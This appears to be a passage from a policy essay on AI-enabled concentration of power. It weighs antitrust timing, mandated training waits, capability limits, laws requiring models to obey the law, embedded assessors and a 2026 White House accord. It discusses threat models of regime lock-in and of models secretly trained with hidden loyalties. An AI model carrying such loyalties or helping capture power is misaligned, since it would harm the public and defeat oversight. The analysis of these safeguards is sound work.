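AGI would weaken Caplan's dilemma. If machines did a state's research and planning, it could keep up with freer countries without educating its future leaders abroad or even letting them read foreign books. Even without AGI, a closed dictatorship can survive beside a much richer and freer neighbour, as North Korea has since 1948. Power there has twice passed from father to son. The regime has nuclear weapons and has had China's support.

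Lock-in might not require a world government. Several regimes with AGI could each control their own people and deter the others from attacking. But they would have to keep upgrading their AI to stay safe from one another, and each upgrade could change the AI's goals.

Each step of the argument for a million-year regime is therefore possible, but the steps interfere with one another. A regime that lasted a century is much easier to imagine, and it would be effectively permanent for everybody born under it. It would have a 90% chance of lasting that long if its chance of falling each year were about 0.1%.

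### Can the law act in time?

Courts and legislatures can stop a concentration of power only if they act before it is complete. Standard Oil dominated American refining by 1880, but the federal government did not bring its decisive case until 1906, and the Supreme Court did not order the break-up until 1911.

Modern antitrust cases are faster, but still too slow. The US government sued Google over its dominance of internet search in October 2020. A judge found in August 2024 that the company had an illegal monopoly, and ruled on remedies in September 2025. ChatGPT did not exist when the case began, but by the end the judge had to consider chatbots as possible competitors. If a three-month lead in AI could be decisive, a five-year case would end far too late.

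American antitrust law also allows a company to become a monopoly by making a better product, though it forbids some other ways of gaining or keeping a monopoly, such as shutting rivals out. A company that pulled ahead because its AI was good at improving AI might not have broken the law.

A court that acted in time could order an AI company to give a copy of its best model to each of several successor companies, though they would still have to divide its chips. The judges who broke up Standard Oil in 1911 did not have this option, because a refinery could not be copied.

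In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei describes political institutions as slow to deal with AI. He wants governments to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This would be faster than an antitrust case, but it wouldn't apply to a company that kept its best model for its own use.

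Governments can also act quickly, as the US government did in June 2026 when it shut off Anthropic's two best models without waiting for a judge or a vote. But the fastest checks on a company are usually those that need approval from the fewest people, and a president who can switch off any company's AI has also gained power.

### Proposals to keep rivals close

Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to sell any model that they use internally. If the rule worked, a company could not keep a vastly better model to itself, so rivals, governments and the public could use it for their own defence. This would help to restore a limit on power that existed in the industrial era, when competitors were never far behind.

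However, a company could comply while charging an enormous price for access or reserving nearly all its chips for itself. The rule would also make the most dangerous models, such as Mythos, available to criminals. Limiting the rule to vetted buyers would be safer, but whoever did the vetting could exclude their opponents.

Another approach is to slow the leader down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily adopting an experimental 14-day wait (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

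Even if every company waited equally long, the wait would make a lead less valuable. Suppose that during an intelligence explosion each new model is twice as capable as the last and takes a month to build:

| Wait after each model | Time for capability to double | Value of a 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 8 times |
| 14 days | about 1.5 months | about 4 times |
| 60 days | about 3 months | about 2 times |
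| 90 days | about 4 months | about 1.7 times |

These figures overstate the effect, because a company could keep working with its older models during the wait. But they still suggest that the difference between 14 and 60 days matters. Enforcement would be difficult, since outsiders can't easily see which model a company's researchers are using.

Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial", which seems fair, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But a voluntary delay is weak evidence that a company would accept one when it expected to win.

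OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies could pass each limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

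A limit on model capability would let followers catch up while the leader waited, but it would not limit how many copies a company ran. If two companies had equally capable models and one had ten times as many chips, it could still run ten times as many AI workers. Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of capability, because further training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

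Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal might also conflict with antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* itself says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Companies would probably need a government's permission to agree on limits, which would give that government a large say in them.

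Agreement among American companies would not be enough either. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded developers in several countries to take part. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Proposals to keep people who can refuse

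Cotra's other rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for a chief executive to change this training secretly. This rule comes closest to restoring the check that reluctant soldiers and officials provide, since an AI system that refused an illegal order would be doing what Moscow's special forces did in 1991.

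Training models to obey the law would protect people less well from a ruler who could rewrite it. Stalin's labour decrees were legal, and machines would have enforced them better than Soviet managers did. Models would have to be trained to uphold constitutional limits as well as ordinary laws, and somebody would have to decide what they should do when a leader and a court disagreed. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks a government is more likely to take partial or full control of AI companies. The president's staff might then decide what the models obeyed.

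Both of Cotra's rules need outsiders to verify them. The most promising candidates are outside assessors who work inside AI companies, as METR's staff have done at Anthropic. A conspiracy to give a model secret loyalties would be harder to hide from people with employee-like access, especially if they could examine the model's training data. Assessors could also warn the public, as disloyal officials have sometimes done.

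Embedded assessors can't stop anything by themselves, and a company that invites them in can ask them to leave. Anthropic has already redacted much of METR's most informative evidence about the speed of its research. Amodei's proposed law would require embedded assessors, which would at least prevent a company from removing them when they were most needed.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is weaker. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. By 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

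The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). This fits the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

An independent board committee might still restrain a chief executive who wanted to misuse a model, but the accord offers no comparable protection against the government. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed on the deadlines, and nonplus estimates that most of the danger comes from routes that involve a country's leader.

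These proposals mostly concern companies, because companies own the leading models. None of them would give workers back their bargaining power or make a society harder to monitor.

### When safeguards centralise control

Rules that the leading companies help write may protect them from competition. Economists call this regulatory capture, and critics have accused Anthropic of seeking it, as Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). If audits and assessors cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. Applying the rules only to companies that train the most capable models would avoid most of this problem.

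In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) raises a broader objection. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages companies to take risks, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow. That is a good reason for somebody other than the leading company to set the terms of a slowdown, though it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea.

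Measures to prevent the misuse of AI or a race to build it can also concentrate power. Restricting a dangerous model to approved users makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but gives those users an advantage over everyone else. Merging rival companies into one national project would end the race between them, but would also leave a single organisation for a would-be dictator to capture. Keeping many companies at a similar level of capability would avoid that, but Cotra points out that a closer race leaves less time to make AI safe.

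Caplan gave the most general version of this warning in 2008, when he suggested that people who wanted the world to unite against catastrophes should consider whether unity was the greater threat. But countries can cooperate on one technology without forming a world government. International inspectors have monitored nuclear facilities for decades without governing the countries they visit. Inspecting large data centres would be much less intrusive than monitoring people.

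The nuclear example also supports part of Caplan's concern. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognised five countries as nuclear powers and barred its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. It probably made the world safer, but it also preserved the advantage of the countries that already had these weapons. An AI treaty could do the same for whoever was ahead when governments signed it.

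Dividing authority would reduce this danger. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, so that oversight would not depend on a single government's willingness to act. Legislatures could also permit companies to run their most capable models only for a fixed, renewable term, as Parliament did with the East India Company's charter. The Company's twenty-year terms would be far too long for AI, and a legislature could refuse renewal only while the country could still manage without the company.
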